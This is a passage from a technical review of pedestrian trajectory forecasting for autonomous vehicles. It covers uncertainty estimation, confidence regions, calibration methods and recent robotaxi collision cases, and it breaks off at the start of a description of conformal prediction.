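More recent official accounts of pedestrian collisions don't identify a wrong forecast as the cause. The closest case is still under investigation. On 23 January 2026 a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she got out of a queued car and crossed quickly between two stopped vehicles. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) and braked before it hit her. Waymo said its software had detected the child and slowed the car (The Washington Times, 2026).

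With the 0.3-second delay and hard braking assumed earlier, a car at 27 km/h needs about 6.4 m to stop. If a child first becomes visible closer than that, even a perfect forecast of her movements from then on comes too late for braking alone to prevent the collision. A useful forecast would have to include the possibility that an unseen child might step out, but a forecaster that predicts paths only for people it has detected can't do this, whether it gives one position or a full distribution. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA asks whether the car showed appropriate caution given the school, the time of day and the children nearby.

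Several other cases involve different faults:

- NHTSA opened an inquiry in 2023 into whether Cruise vehicles were cautious enough around pedestrians. It closed the inquiry with a recall over what the vehicles did after a collision.
- Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) concerns vehicles that could move off after losing track of a person lying beside them, which is a tracking fault.
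- NHTSA linked hard braking by Zoox vehicles to four collisions, each involving a vulnerable road user.
- A man died in Dallas in August 2026 after another car hit him and threw him into a Waymo vehicle in the opposite lane, according to police cited in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026).

Tempe is therefore the only one of these pedestrian cases in which investigators found that the software failed to predict the person's path, and that software was an early test version. This record can't show how often forecasts of pedestrians are wrong, because officials usually document a wrong forecast only if it contributes to a collision.

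### What the fleet record adds

Recall reports describe only failures, so they can't show how robotaxis compare with human drivers overall. According to *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026), Waymo promotes data in which its robotaxis cause serious injury crashes much less often than human drivers do.

If the comparison is sound, a vehicle can be safer than a human driver even though its forecasts are sometimes wrong. But crash rates depend on the whole vehicle, including its sensors, its reaction time and how readily it slows down, so they don't measure how much the forecasts contributed. Many serious injury crashes may also not involve pedestrians, and crash rates exclude near misses. Maxwell also summarises a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo's record is also not evidence that point forecasts are safe, because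 the company's published research uses probabilistic ones.

### How companies represent the future now

Companies publish research more readily than they describe the software in their cars, so their current practice is only partly visible. Waymo's research shows the general direction. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues trained networks on 500,000 hours of driving to jointly forecast other road users' motion and plan the vehicle's own path. The networks generate one possible future per run, step by step, much as a language model generates text, and repeated runs produce different futures.

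Software can group similar futures and weight each group by its share of the runs. The pedestrian at the kerb might wait in 80 of 100 runs and walk in the other 20. The planner then receives both possibilities, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, instead of one position.

Sampling road users jointly also captures how their actions depend on each other. A pedestrian may walk only if an approaching van gives way. Separate forecasts might give her a 50% chance of walking and the van a 50% chance of continuing, and a planner that treated these as independent would calculate a 25% chance of both. In joint samples, she almost never walks unless the van gives way.

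Some designs have no separate forecasting stage. In October 2025, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, described one in which a single network turns camera images and other sensor data into driving commands. Waymo has partly merged forecasting with planning. Its paper *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large model that predicts the behaviour of other road users and generates paths for the car. Other onboard software then checks those paths.

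The argument against point forecasts doesn't apply directly to a network that never passes a forecast to a planner. Such a network may learn caution by imitating drivers who slow down near people at the kerb. But its developers still have to find out whether it allows for an unlikely crossing, and it may not output a probability to compare with what pedestrians do. The averaging problem can also affect the vehicle's own path. If half the drivers in the training data pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a network trained to output a single path and minimise its mean squared error will learn to steer toward the middle.

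A system that forecasts several futures has the same problem as a single-position forecast if its planner keeps only the most likely one, because the planner then ignores the chance that a person at the kerb steps into the car's path. Using too few samples can have the same effect. If a pedestrian has a 1% chance of stepping out, 100 independent samples will miss that possibility about 37% of the time, even though the risk is ten times the illustrative braking threshold of 1 in 1,000.

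## From a single position to a distribution and a confidence region

The examples so far assume that the size of a forecast's error is known. In practice, the software has to estimate it for each pedestrian, and a good estimate depends on what causes the error.

### Why forecasts miss

Pedestrians have less inertia than cars, so they can stop or turn almost at once. In *Goal-Oriented Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, Wu, Ruenz and colleagues add that a person's path depends on her destination, the road layout and other road users. An autonomous vehicle can observe the road and the other road users, but not the destination.

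The forecast errors that matter most to a driver come from pedestrians' hidden intentions. Uhlemann, Fent and Lienkamp (2023) compared five neural forecasters with a constant-velocity model in *Evaluating Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Methods with Respect to Autonomous Driving*. All of them had trouble with people who switched between standing and walking. The researchers wrote that an outside observer can hardly determine a person's inner state, and they left open whether some pedestrian behaviour is unpredictable.

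Pedestrians also react to the car. *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving* (Zabolotnii, Muhammad and Muhammad, 2024) points out that a forecast changes the car's plan, and the car's movement then changes what the pedestrian does. A forecast that was right for a car holding its speed may be wrong once the car brakes. Wu and colleagues deal with this by making the forecast depend on the car's planned path, so that a planner can compare how the pedestrian would probably behave under different plans.

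Sensor noise adds further error. If each measured position is independently off by about 5 cm, and the software calculates velocity from two positions 0.4 seconds apart, the velocity is off by about √2 × 0.05 / 0.4 ≈ 0.18 m/s. This shifts a straight-line forecast by 0.85 m after 4.8 seconds. When Uhlemann, Zhou and colleagues installed a forecaster on an automated vehicle (*Snapshot*, 2024), noisy detections made its predicted paths inconsistent until they retrained it with small random errors added to the recorded positions.

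The last source of error is a situation the training data do not cover. The same forecaster, trained only on full one-second histories, had an average displacement error (ADE) of up to 2.14 m when it received shorter histories, as it would for a person who has just come into view. After the team randomly removed positions during training, the ADE with only two observed positions was 0.62 m.

Researchers distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. *Evidential Uncertainty Estimation for Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction* (Marvi, Rist and colleagues, 2025) defines aleatoric uncertainty as randomness inherent in the data, such as sensor noise, which more data can't reduce. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model hasn't learned, for example because its training data included too few similar cases, and better data or a better model can reduce it. If one in five pedestrians at a certain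 kind of kerb steps out, and nothing visible distinguishes those who do from those who don't, the uncertainty about whether a given pedestrian will step out is aleatoric. Uncertainty about what an electric scooter rider will do is largely epistemic if the training data contain no scooter riders.

The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty is less firm than their definitions suggest. A forecaster without a map may treat a turn toward a crosswalk as random, but one with a map could anticipate it. Marvi and colleagues also cite evidence that models' estimates of the two kinds are strongly correlated, so methods that claim to separate them may partly measure the same thing. Developers can still use the distinction to judge whether collecting more data would help, but a planner has to allow for both kinds.

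Whatever their source, position errors grow with the forecast horizon. The error from a wrong speed grows in proportion to time, while the error from a wrong acceleration grows with the square of time. An acceleration error of 0.2 m/s² therefore contributes less than a speed error of 0.2 m/s after one second (0.1 m against 0.2 m) but more after 4.8 seconds (2.3 m against 0.96 m). For this reason, *SANDO* (2026) describes a robot planning system that uses acceleration to track moving obstacles but not to forecast their motion. This keeps errors in estimated acceleration out of the forecast, but a person who speeds up will still depart from it.

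### How well a straight line does

The constant-velocity model repeats a pedestrian's last step. Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019), in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, tested it on the ETH/UCY recordings against neural networks that were then among the best. The constant-velocity model had an ADE of 0.39 m and a final displacement error (FDE) of 0.83 m. The two best single-forecast networks had ADEs of 0.44 m and 0.45 m, and FDEs of 0.91 m and 0.94 m. A constant-acceleration model did much worse, with an ADE of 0.84 m, as the arithmetic above suggests.

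They then looked for reasons why the networks did no better:

- **Habits of particular places.** In the Hotel scene most people walk at right angles to the main direction in the other four scenes, so a network trained on those four had learned the wrong habit. Its ADE there was 1.59 m. When the team trained it on relative movements and rotated the recorded paths at random, the error fell to 0.30 m, close to the 0.27 m of the constant-velocity model.
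- **Redundant history.** Networks trained on only the latest movement did as well as those given the full 3.2 seconds.
- **Interactions.** Even when the team supplied the true future paths of a person's 12 nearest neighbours, the forecasts did not improve. Either interactions rarely changed people's paths much, or the networks could not use the information.

Later tests have given mixed results. The table lists the ADE of the constant-velocity model beside that of the best network in each test.

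| Data and year of test | Constant velocity | Best network, one forecast | Best network, closest of several |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETH/UCY, 2019 | 0.39 m | 0.44 m | 0.32 m (of 20) |
| ETH/UCY, 2023 | 0.52 m | 0.56 m | 0.23 m (of 20) |
| Drives in Tartu, 2024 | 1.61 m | 1.75 m | 0.92 m (of 10) |
| Argoverse 2 traffic data, 2024 | 0.79 m | 0.57 m | not tested |

The errors can be compared only within a row. Even the two ETH/UCY rows show different errors for the same model, perhaps partly because Schöller and colleagues also scored some paths shorter than 4.8 seconds.

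Zabolotnii and colleagues got the Tartu result by replaying more than four hours of sensor data from an automated vehicle in the Estonian city. Their test is the most realistic of these in that the forecasters had to work with the errors of real detection and tracking software. But the team could not train the networks on such noisy data, so it used networks already trained on other recordings. The test therefore measured how well the networks transferred to a new place as much as how well they forecast. The only network that used a map transferred worst, with an ADE of 2.59 m.

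*Snapshot* shows the clearest advantage for neural forecasting. Uhlemann and colleagues trained and tested their network on pedestrians in traffic, with a six-second horizon and about 127,000 test samples. The network's ADE was 29% lower than the constant-velocity model's. Removing the map raised the network's FDE by about 20 cm, and removing the other road users raised it by 4 cm. So the constant-velocity model's success on ETH/UCY owed a lot to small training sets and to scenes without traffic, where a map helps less.

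Uhlemann and colleagues also argue in *Snapshot* that only the most likely path matters in the short term, because it determines whether the person will cross in front of the car. This is reasonable when one outcome is nearly certain, but a planner would still have to allow for the error in that path, which averaged 1.25 m at the end of their network's forecasts.

Accuracy on ETH/UCY is still improving, but slowly. *Large Foundation Models for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists an ADE of 0.22 m and an FDE of 0.32 m for a forecaster built on a language model, counting only the closest of its candidate paths. *Reverberation* (2025) describes recent gains on the standard pedestrian data as increasingly marginal. *TrajEvo* (2025) found that constant velocity generally outperformed more elaborate hand-written rules.

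The networks' large advantage in the last column needs careful interpretation. Schöller and colleagues made 20 constant-velocity forecasts, each turned through a random angle, typically 25 degrees. Scoring only the forecast closest to the pedestrian's actual path cut the ADE from 0.39 m to 0.28 m, which beat both generative networks in their test. The turns used no information about the pedestrian, so the gain came only from spreading the forecasts more widely.

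### Training a network to estimate its own error

A network can output a probability distribution directly. In the simplest version it gives a mean position μ and a standard deviation σ for each coordinate at each future step. The recorded data contain only positions, so the training has to teach the network a suitable σ without ever supplying one. It does so through the loss, the quantity that training minimises. For a recorded position y, the Gaussian loss is, apart from a constant,

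½ ln σ² + (y − μ)² / 2σ².

The first term penalises a large σ. The second penalises large errors, and penalises them more when σ is small. If the error is 1 m, the loss is 6.6 for σ = 0.25 m, 0.5 for σ = 1 m and 1.4 for σ = 4 m. The loss is lowest when σ equals the size of the actual error, here 1 m. Over many pedestrians, training pushes σ toward the typical error in similar situations, so σ can be small for steady walkers and large for children at play. With two coordinates, the network outputs a covariance matrix, which also describes whether errors in the two directions are correlated.

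A Gaussian has one peak and a symmetrical shape. Kress and colleagues avoided these restrictions by dividing the ground into cells and training a network to give each cell a probability. Such a forecast can follow the edge of a pavement or exclude the space occupied by a wall. With ordinary training the distributions tended to be too narrow, so they spread each recorded position over neighbouring cells. At their horizon of 2.5 seconds, the map mattered much less to the forecast than the person's past movement.

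Mixtures represent separate actions more compactly. A mixture forecast is a weighted sum of Gaussians,

p(x) = π₁N(x; μ₁, Σ₁) + π₂N(x; μ₂, Σ₂) + …,

where each component describes one mode, with its own probability π, mean μ and covariance Σ. For the person at the kerb, one component would have a weight of 0.8 and lie on the pavement, and the other would have a weight of 0.2 and lie in the road.

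Training needs a rule to keep the components apart. If every recorded path adjusted every component equally, all of them would move toward the average. Under the usual "winner takes all" rule, each recorded path adjusts only the component closest to it, and a separate part of the loss trains the probabilities. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (Yadav, Bohn and Meisen, 2026) describes a recent forecaster of this kind, although it predicts the automated vehicle's own path rather than those of pedestrians. Even with this rule, mixture networks are known to suffer from mode collapse, in which several components describe the same behaviour and no component describes a less common one.

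The network in *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (Zhang and Alanwar, 2026) outputs a choice between modes and splits the uncertainty within each mode into random noise and a drift of limited size that persists over the whole path. If a person turns out to be walking slightly faster than forecast, the first few observations reveal the drift and narrow the forecast for all later steps. After eight new positions on ETH/UCY, the standard deviation had shrunk by 24%, against 4% for a mixture of similar size. The ADE for the closest of 20 paths was also lower, at 0.20 m against 0.32 m. But the mixture gave a higher probability density to the positions people actually reached.

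### Thirty forecasts from one network

The σ in a Gaussian output mainly represents aleatoric uncertainty. It may be far too small for situations unlike the training data, because nothing in the loss corrects it there. A common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to vary the network and measure how much its forecasts change.

Monte Carlo dropout does this with a single network. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's internal signals. Developers normally use it only in training, to stop the network from fitting the training data too closely. In 2016, Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on during prediction too, so that each pass through the network gives a slightly different answer.

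Nayak and colleagues applied this method to pedestrians. They used three networks: an LSTM, which processes a path step by step and keeps a memory of earlier steps; a 1D CNN, which slides small filters along the path; and a CNN-LSTM, which combines the two. They cut about 420 recorded paths from the ETH data into 1,597 overlapping sequences, using 1,260 for training and 337 for testing. For each forecast, they ran the network 30 times with 20% dropout. They took the mean of the 30 paths as the predicted path and their spread as the uncertainty.

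The table compares the ADE of the ordinary forecast, with dropout off, to that of the mean path, on three sets of recordings.

| Network | ETH | ZARA1 | ZARA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.54 → 0.55 m | 0.51 → 0.51 m | 0.53 → 0.54 m |
| 1D CNN | 0.71 → 0.69 m | 0.75 → 0.73 m | 0.86 → 0.85 m |
| CNN-LSTM | 0.68 → 0.48 m | 0.73 → 0.50 m | 0.95 → 0.77 m |

The CNN-LSTM improved by 29% on ETH, and its FDE fell from 1.11 m to 0.82 m. The LSTM did not improve, and the 1D CNN improved very little. Nayak and colleagues concluded that the mean path of a probabilistic model is closer to the truth than a deterministic forecast, but the results from two of their three networks hardly support this. They suggested that the CNN-LSTM does well because its first layers extract features efficiently. That might explain its low error, but not why dropout helped it so much more than the others. The size of the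 gain may be specific to that network. The test could also have been too easy if overlapping sequences from the same person fell into both the training and test sets.

For a planner, the spread matters more than the mean. The team counted how often the true position lay within two standard deviations of the mean, a range that should contain it about 95% of the time. The best result was about 90%, for the LSTM along the main direction of walking at a horizon of 3.2 seconds, so the true position still fell outside the range about twice as often as it should. Beyond 4.8 seconds, the best network reached about 80%, or four times as many misses as intended. Every network's figures were lower for sideways movement. A region covering both directions would contain the pedestrian no more often than the lower of the two figures.

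Part of the reason is that the method captured only epistemic uncertainty. Each pass produced a position with no estimate of noise, so the spread measured how much the answer depended on which signals dropout left on, not how much people vary in the same situation. The spread also depended on the dropout rate. When the team raised it from 20% to 40%, the spread along the walking direction grew markedly in the example they plotted, although the pedestrian and the training data were the same. A developer can therefore make the region wider or narrower without learning anything new about pedestrians. The experiment did not include a planner, so the method's effect on driving is unknown.

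### Several networks instead of one

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same data from different random starting points. Where the data are plentiful the networks tend to agree, and where the data are thin they may not. In their later work, Nayak and Eskandarian (2025), in *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and constrained trajectory optimisation*, used an ensemble of three networks, each of which outputs a Gaussian. This supplied the aleatoric part that the dropout experiment lacked. They combined the outputs as follows:

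total variance = average of the networks' variances + variance of their means.

The first term estimates aleatoric uncertainty and the second estimates epistemic uncertainty. Suppose three networks forecast that a person will be 0.8 m, 1.0 m and 1.5 m into the road, with standard deviations of 0.3 m, 0.4 m and 0.5 m. The average variance is 0.167 m² and the variance of the means is 0.087 m², so the total variance is 0.253 m² and the standard deviation is 0.50 m. About a third of the total variance comes from disagreement between the networks. A planner that used only the first network would use a standard deviation of 0.3 m.

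Both methods remain in use. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) applies both dropout and ensembles to vehicles on highways. *Reliable uncertainty quantification for 2D/3D anatomical landmark localization using multi-output conformal prediction* (2025), a paper on medical images, cites an argument by Fort and colleagues that ensembles generally do better because their members are less alike. But the members still share their training data. If no one in those data ever walks out from between parked cars, all three networks may produce the same wrong forecast, and the second term will be small when it ought to be large.

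An ensemble of three also takes three times the computation of one network, and 30 dropout passes take 30 times. Marvi and colleagues estimate both kinds of uncertainty in a single pass. Their network outputs a distribution over μ and σ, and another over the mode probabilities. It can represent an estimate of 80% waiting and 20% crossing as resting on the equivalent of 10 similar cases or 100. Under the formula they use, the standard deviation of the 20% would be about 12 percentage points with 10 cases and 4 with 100. A planner could be more careful with 10 cases, even though the estimate is the same.

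### Sampling possible futures

Generative models produce sample paths instead of a formula for the distribution. A conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE) draws random numbers and converts them into a path that fits the person's past movement. A generative adversarial network (GAN) also starts from random numbers, but it trains against a second network that is trained to distinguish generated paths from real ones. A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it over many steps until a plausible path remains. All three can represent curved paths and unusually shaped distributions that a few Gaussians can't.

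According to Wu and colleagues, CVAEs and GANs often suffer from mode collapse, diffusion models need a lot of computation, and any sampler may give different results for the same scene, which makes the estimated collision risk unsteady. For example, if the true chance of crossing is 20%, the share of crossings among 20 independent samples has a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 20) ≈ 9 percentage points, so the estimate might be 10% in one planning cycle and 30% in the next with no change in the pedestrian's behaviour. More samples would steady the estimate but take more time. In Zhang and Alanwar's comparison on ETH/UCY, a diffusion model was about 530 times slower than their own network and no more accurate, though they had tuned the diffusion model only lightly.

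As an alternative, Wu and colleagues calculate the distribution without sampling. Their method identifies places the person may be heading for, estimates the probability of each from her movement so far, and adds up the forecasts:

P(position) = Σ P(goal | movement so far) × P(position | goal, movement so far), summed over the goals.

The method always gives the same probabilities for the same input, and an engineer can inspect which destination led it to forecast a crossing. But it has to divide positions, directions and speeds into cells, which introduces systematic errors.

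### Drawing the ellipse

A planner that avoids a fixed area needs to convert the distribution into a confidence region. For a single Gaussian the region is an ellipse. Suppose the forecast position of a pedestrian has a standard deviation of 0.8 m along her direction of walking and 0.4 m across it, with independent errors. Let x and y be the distances from the forecast position in those two directions. Points of equal probability density satisfy

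(x/0.8)² + (y/0.4)² = k²,

and the ellipse with this edge contains a share 1 − e^(−k²/2) of the probability. For 95%, k² must be −2 ln 0.05 = 5.99, so k = 2.45. The half-axes are then 2.45 × 0.8 = 1.96 m and 2.45 × 0.4 = 0.98 m.

Using two standard deviations is an easy mistake here. That range holds about 95% of a Gaussian in one dimension, but in two dimensions the ellipse with k = 2 holds only 1 − e^(−2) = 86%. The pedestrian would be outside it nearly three times as often as a designer expecting 95% had planned. An ellipse of one standard deviation holds 39%. The ellipse that Nayak and Eskandarian describe has half-axes of one standard deviation plus the pedestrian's radius. The radius allows for the size of her body, so only the standard deviation allows for errors in the forecast.

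If she walks diagonally across the map, the ellipse must turn with her. At 45 degrees, the same forecast has a variance of 0.4 m² along each map axis and a covariance of 0.24 m² between them. The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are 0.64 and 0.16, whose square roots are the original 0.8 m and 0.4 m, and its eigenvectors give the directions of the ellipse's axes. Dropping the covariance would produce a circle with a radius of 1.55 m, which is 0.4 m too short along her path and almost 0.6 m too wide across it. Nayak and colleagues could leave out the covariance in 2022 because it was negligible in their data, where people walked mainly along one axis.

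### One ellipse for two choices

The ellipse is a poor fit for a person who may either wait or cross. Suppose the pedestrian at the kerb has an 80% chance of waiting and a 20% chance of being 3.5 m into the road, with an error of 0.3 m in each direction around both positions. A single Gaussian with the same mean and variance is centred 0.7 m into the road and has a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.8 × 3.5² + 0.3²) ≈ 1.43 m across the road. Its 95% ellipse stretches from 2.8 m behind the kerb to 4.2 m into the road and covers 8.1 m². The pedestrian is unlikely to be in most of that area, including the centre, where the Gaussian is densest. Zhang and Alanwar make the same objection to any single convex region, because it must include everything between the modes.

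Two 95% circles, one around each position, would each have a radius of 0.73 m and together cover 3.4 m². They would also contain her 95% of the time, and they would leave the space between them free.

The large ellipse is less safe and less efficient than the two circles. It also contains her about 95% of the time overall, but its narrow end lies in the road, so it leaves out about 18% of the positions she may reach by crossing and less than 2% of those where she waits. The two circles leave out 5% of each.

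A less likely crossing can fall entirely outside the region. If the chance of crossing is 4% instead of 20%, the 95% ellipse reaches only 2.0 m into the road, while the strip where the car will pass starts at 2.6 m. The ellipse still contains her about 95% of the time, because she nearly always waits. A car that only avoided this ellipse would have a 4% chance of hitting her, forty times the illustrative threshold of 1 in 1,000.

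## Checking and correcting the stated confidence level

The dropout experiment by Nayak and colleagues showed that a forecaster's regions may contain pedestrians much less often than the stated confidence level implies. Developers can detect this only by comparing many forecasts with where pedestrians went. They can then train the forecaster differently or resize its regions.

### Reliability and sharpness

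To measure calibration, which they call reliability, Hetzel and colleagues draw random positions from each forecast distribution. They then calculate the share of these positions whose probability density is at least as high as the density at the pedestrian's actual position. If the share is 70%, the pedestrian was on the edge of the forecast's 70% region. Over many well-calibrated forecasts, pedestrians should be inside the 70% region 70% of the time, and the same should hold at every other level.

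The average reliability score is 100% minus the mean gap between stated and observed frequency. The minimum reliability score is 100% minus the largest gap at any confidence level and any forecast step. Hetzel and colleagues call a forecaster thoroughly reliable if its average score is at least 95% and its minimum score is at least 90%.

A forecaster could score well on reliability by giving every pedestrian the same wide distribution, matched to the average spread of errors, but a car using its forecasts would brake for people it could safely pass. Researchers therefore also measure sharpness, the area of the region at a given confidence level. If two forecasters are equally reliable, the one with smaller regions leaves the car more room.

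Hetzel and colleagues scored four well-known forecasters and their own on the ETH/UCY recordings.

| Forecaster | Average reliability | Minimum reliability | ADE, closest of 20 paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 64.9% | 30.9% | 0.30 m |
| Social-Implicit | 82.7% | 62.5% | 0.33 m |
| MID | 84.6% | 65.9% | 0.21 m |
| FlowChain | 86.5% | 62.2% | 0.29 m |
| Hetzel and colleagues | 91.1% | 72.5% | 0.26 m |

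None of the five met the standard. Trajectron++ and FlowChain differ by only 1 cm in displacement error, but the average gap between stated and observed frequency is 35 percentage points for Trajectron++ and 13.5 for FlowChain. A developer who chose between them by displacement error would not notice the difference in calibration.

The team's own network did better when trained on four larger sets of traffic recordings, with an average reliability of 95.6% and a minimum of 88.0%. When it had observed a person for only 0.1 seconds, the average fell to 86.7% and the minimum to 68.4%, so its stated probabilities were least trustworthy for people who had just come into view.

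### Testing an ellipse

For a forecaster that outputs a single Gaussian, there is a simpler check. It uses the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the pedestrian was from the forecast position in units of the forecast's own standard deviations:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where x is her actual position, μ the forecast mean and Σ the covariance matrix. Take the earlier ellipse, with standard deviations of 0.8 m along her path and 0.4 m across it. If she ends up 1.2 m further along than forecast and 0.6 m to the side, d² = (1.2/0.8)² + (0.6/0.4)² = 4.5.

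If the Gaussian is right, d² follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, and the share of cases with d² below c is 1 − e^(−c/2), the same formula that gave the size of the ellipse. A d² of 4.5 puts her on the edge of the 89% region. The ellipses of one, two and three standard deviations have d² values of 1, 4 and 9 at their edges, and should contain 39%, 86% and 99% of cases.

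If a forecaster gives standard deviations that are half the true values, every d² is four times too large, and the 95% ellipse contains the pedestrian only 53% of the time. If it gives twice the true values, the ellipse almost always contains her but covers four times the necessary area. Displacement error uses only μ, so it is the same in both cases.

### Why ordinary training can give the wrong size

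Most Gaussian forecasters learn by minimising the negative log-likelihood (NLL), the Gaussian loss described earlier. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell, 2026) argues that this makes their regions unreliable. One part of the loss favours a small covariance and the other a large one, so training may settle on the wrong size. The paper adds that the loss rewards d² values close to zero, although a correct forecast produces a wide range of them.

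The second argument is too strong, because enlarging σ to shrink d² raises the other part of the loss. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the loss is lowest when the covariance is correct, and the average d² is then 2, the chi-squared mean. Hetzel and colleagues also trained with NLL, and their network was fairly reliable on large data sets, but they too warn that a low NLL doesn't guarantee reliability. There are two practical reasons why training may miss the correct covariance.

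One cause is overfitting. A network that has partly memorised its training paths makes smaller errors on them than on the paths of new pedestrians, and it learns its σ from those smaller errors. If the typical error is 0.2 m in training and 0.4 m on the street, coverage falls to the 53% calculated above.

Real errors may also not be Gaussian. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 m for nine people in ten and 1.5 m for the tenth, and the forecaster can't tell them apart. The best single Gaussian has a standard deviation of 0.55 m. The region that should contain 39% of people then contains 74%, while the region that should contain 99% contains only 95%. The forecast overstates the uncertainty near the centre and understates it at the edge, where low-risk planning needs it to be accurate.

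Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues found this pattern in Social-LSTM, a network that forecasts each pedestrian with an LSTM and shares information between neighbours. After ordinary training, its 39% regions contained people about 54% of the time on average across four data sets. Its 86% regions contained them 78% of the time, and its 99% regions 89%.

### A loss that targets calibration

To correct the stated confidence, the team includes the chi-squared check in training. At each forecast step, the software calculates d² for all the pedestrians and estimates the distribution of these values using kernel density estimation, which replaces each value with a narrow bell curve and adds the curves up. The result is smooth, so training can adjust the network to bring it closer to the chi-squared distribution. The calibration loss is the average difference between the cumulative forms of the two distributions.

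A network could satisfy this loss with poor positions and correspondingly large covariances, so the team added a term for the error of the mean:

loss = β × (calibration loss) + (average error of the forecast mean).

The team trained four existing networks with both losses, without changing the networks' designs. The networks were VLSTM (a plain LSTM), SLSTM (the Social-LSTM), and Social-STGCNN and DSTIGCN, which both represent interactions between people as a graph. The weight β was between 1 and 4, depending on the network. The team used 70% of the recordings in each of four ETH/UCY data sets (ETH, HOTEL, ZARA and UNIV) for training and the rest for testing.

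The table gives averages over the four data sets, with results from ordinary training before the arrow and results from the new loss after it. The gap is the mean difference between stated and observed frequency over 100 confidence levels.

| Network | Gap (percentage points) | ADE |
|---|---|---|
| VLSTM | 12.3 → 5.1 | 1.06 → 0.78 m |
| SLSTM | 12.0 → 7.0 | 0.95 → 0.77 m |
| Social-STGCNN | 13.8 → 9.7 | 1.48 → 1.05 m |
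| DSTIGCN | 10.9 → 5.6 | 0.56 → 1.11 m |

The gap shrank in 15 of the 16 combinations of network and data set. The exception was Social-STGCNN on ETH, where it grew from 10.7 to 16.2 points. The large changes in ADE also occurred on ETH, which is so small that the networks overfitted it. On the other three data sets, the new loss changed ADE by at most 8 cm.

The team also tested an earlier remedy, which penalises the Mahalanobis distance itself. This penalty made the Social-LSTM's regions far too large near the centre. Regions meant to contain the pedestrian 39% of the time did so 74% of the time, and the average gap rose from 12.0 to 24.8 points.

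The new loss did not fully correct the outer regions. On average, SLSTM's 99% regions contained people only 94% of the time, so they missed more than five times as often as they should. The correction also worked poorly in new places. When the team trained DSTIGCN on the other data sets and tested it on the one left out, the gap was 15.2 points with the new loss and 19.6 with the old. On ZARA, the gap was larger with the new loss (14.4 points) than with the old (10.3). This test is closer than the one in the table to the conditions a car faces on streets its developers never recorded.

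### Driving a robot with the corrected forecasts

Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues then placed a simulated robot among the recorded pedestrians and had it cross the scene. The robot was 40 cm wide and could move at up to 3 m/s. Its planner used the forecast distributions to limit the risk of collision. They did 268 runs with each version of each network. The table shows the share of runs that ended in a collision, both for networks with ordinary training and for those trained with the new loss.

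| Network | ETH | HOTEL | ZARA | UNIV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLSTM | 16 → 9% | 9 → 11% | 18 → 11% | 17 → 10% |
| SLSTM | 9 → 16% | 5 → 9% | 16 → 12% | 15 → 13% |
| Social-STGCNN | 5 → 7% | 20 → 14% | 22 → 20% | 29 → 15% |
| DSTIGCN | 20 → 9% | 6 → 9% | 15 → 15% | 23 → 21% |

Collisions became less frequent in ten of the sixteen pairs and more frequent in five. The unweighted average collision rate fell from 15.3% to 12.6%. All five increases were on ETH and HOTEL. In two of them, both on ETH, calibration had barely improved or had worsened. The team concluded that large improvements in calibration tend to produce more successful runs, while small ones make no noticeable difference.

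The clearest success is Social-STGCNN on UNIV, the most crowded data set. Its calibration gap fell from 13.2 to 5.6 points, and its collision rate from 29% to 15%. The share of time the robot spent within 0.6 m of someone also fell, from 15% to 8%. Travel time rose by only about 1%, so the robot didn't gain this safety by waiting.

The DSTIGCN result on ETH is harder to interpret. With the new loss, its ADE rose from 1.14 m to 3.25 m, yet the collision rate fell from 20% to 9%. Its 99% regions contained people only 62% of the time before the change and 95% of the time afterwards. The regions had to be very large to reach that coverage, because the predicted positions were more than 3 m off on average. The robot took about twice as long to reach its goal, and its path grew from 15.8 m to 20.6 m. This outcome makes sense, since a planner should keep its distance when the stated uncertainty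 correctly shows that a forecast is poor. But enlarging the old regions might have had the same effect, and the experiment didn't test that.

Travel time rose in 13 of the 16 pairs, so some of the lower collision rates may also reflect greater caution. The samples are small. ETH had 44 runs, so the drop from 20% to 9% is from nine collisions to four. The runs aren't independent, because the team reused each recorded clip for four robot routes and successive clips overlapped by half. The recorded pedestrians also couldn't step aside for the robot, which probably made collisions more common than they would be among real people. The test gives moderate support to the view that calibration makes planning safer, but it did not include a planner that used point forecasts.

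### Resizing regions after training

Developers can also leave the network as it is and correct its regions afterwards. *Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion* (2026) does this for a pedestrian forecaster, using 10% of the data held out from training. For each forecast step, the method finds a factor that scales the predicted standard deviations. A factor above 1 means the forecaster was overconfident at that step.

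The method chooses the factors by minimising the NLL, the same loss that can cause the problem. The loss does less harm here because the data are new to the network and the method fits only a few numbers. For a single Gaussian, the best factor is √(average d² / 2). If the average d² on the new data is 8 instead of 2, the method doubles the standard deviations. This scaling corrects the size of the regions but not their shape.

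Split conformal prediction avoids assumptions about the shape of the error distribution. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, apply it to pedestrian forecasts. For a position at one future moment, it works like this:

1. Train the forecaster on one set of recordings and set aside another set of k examples.
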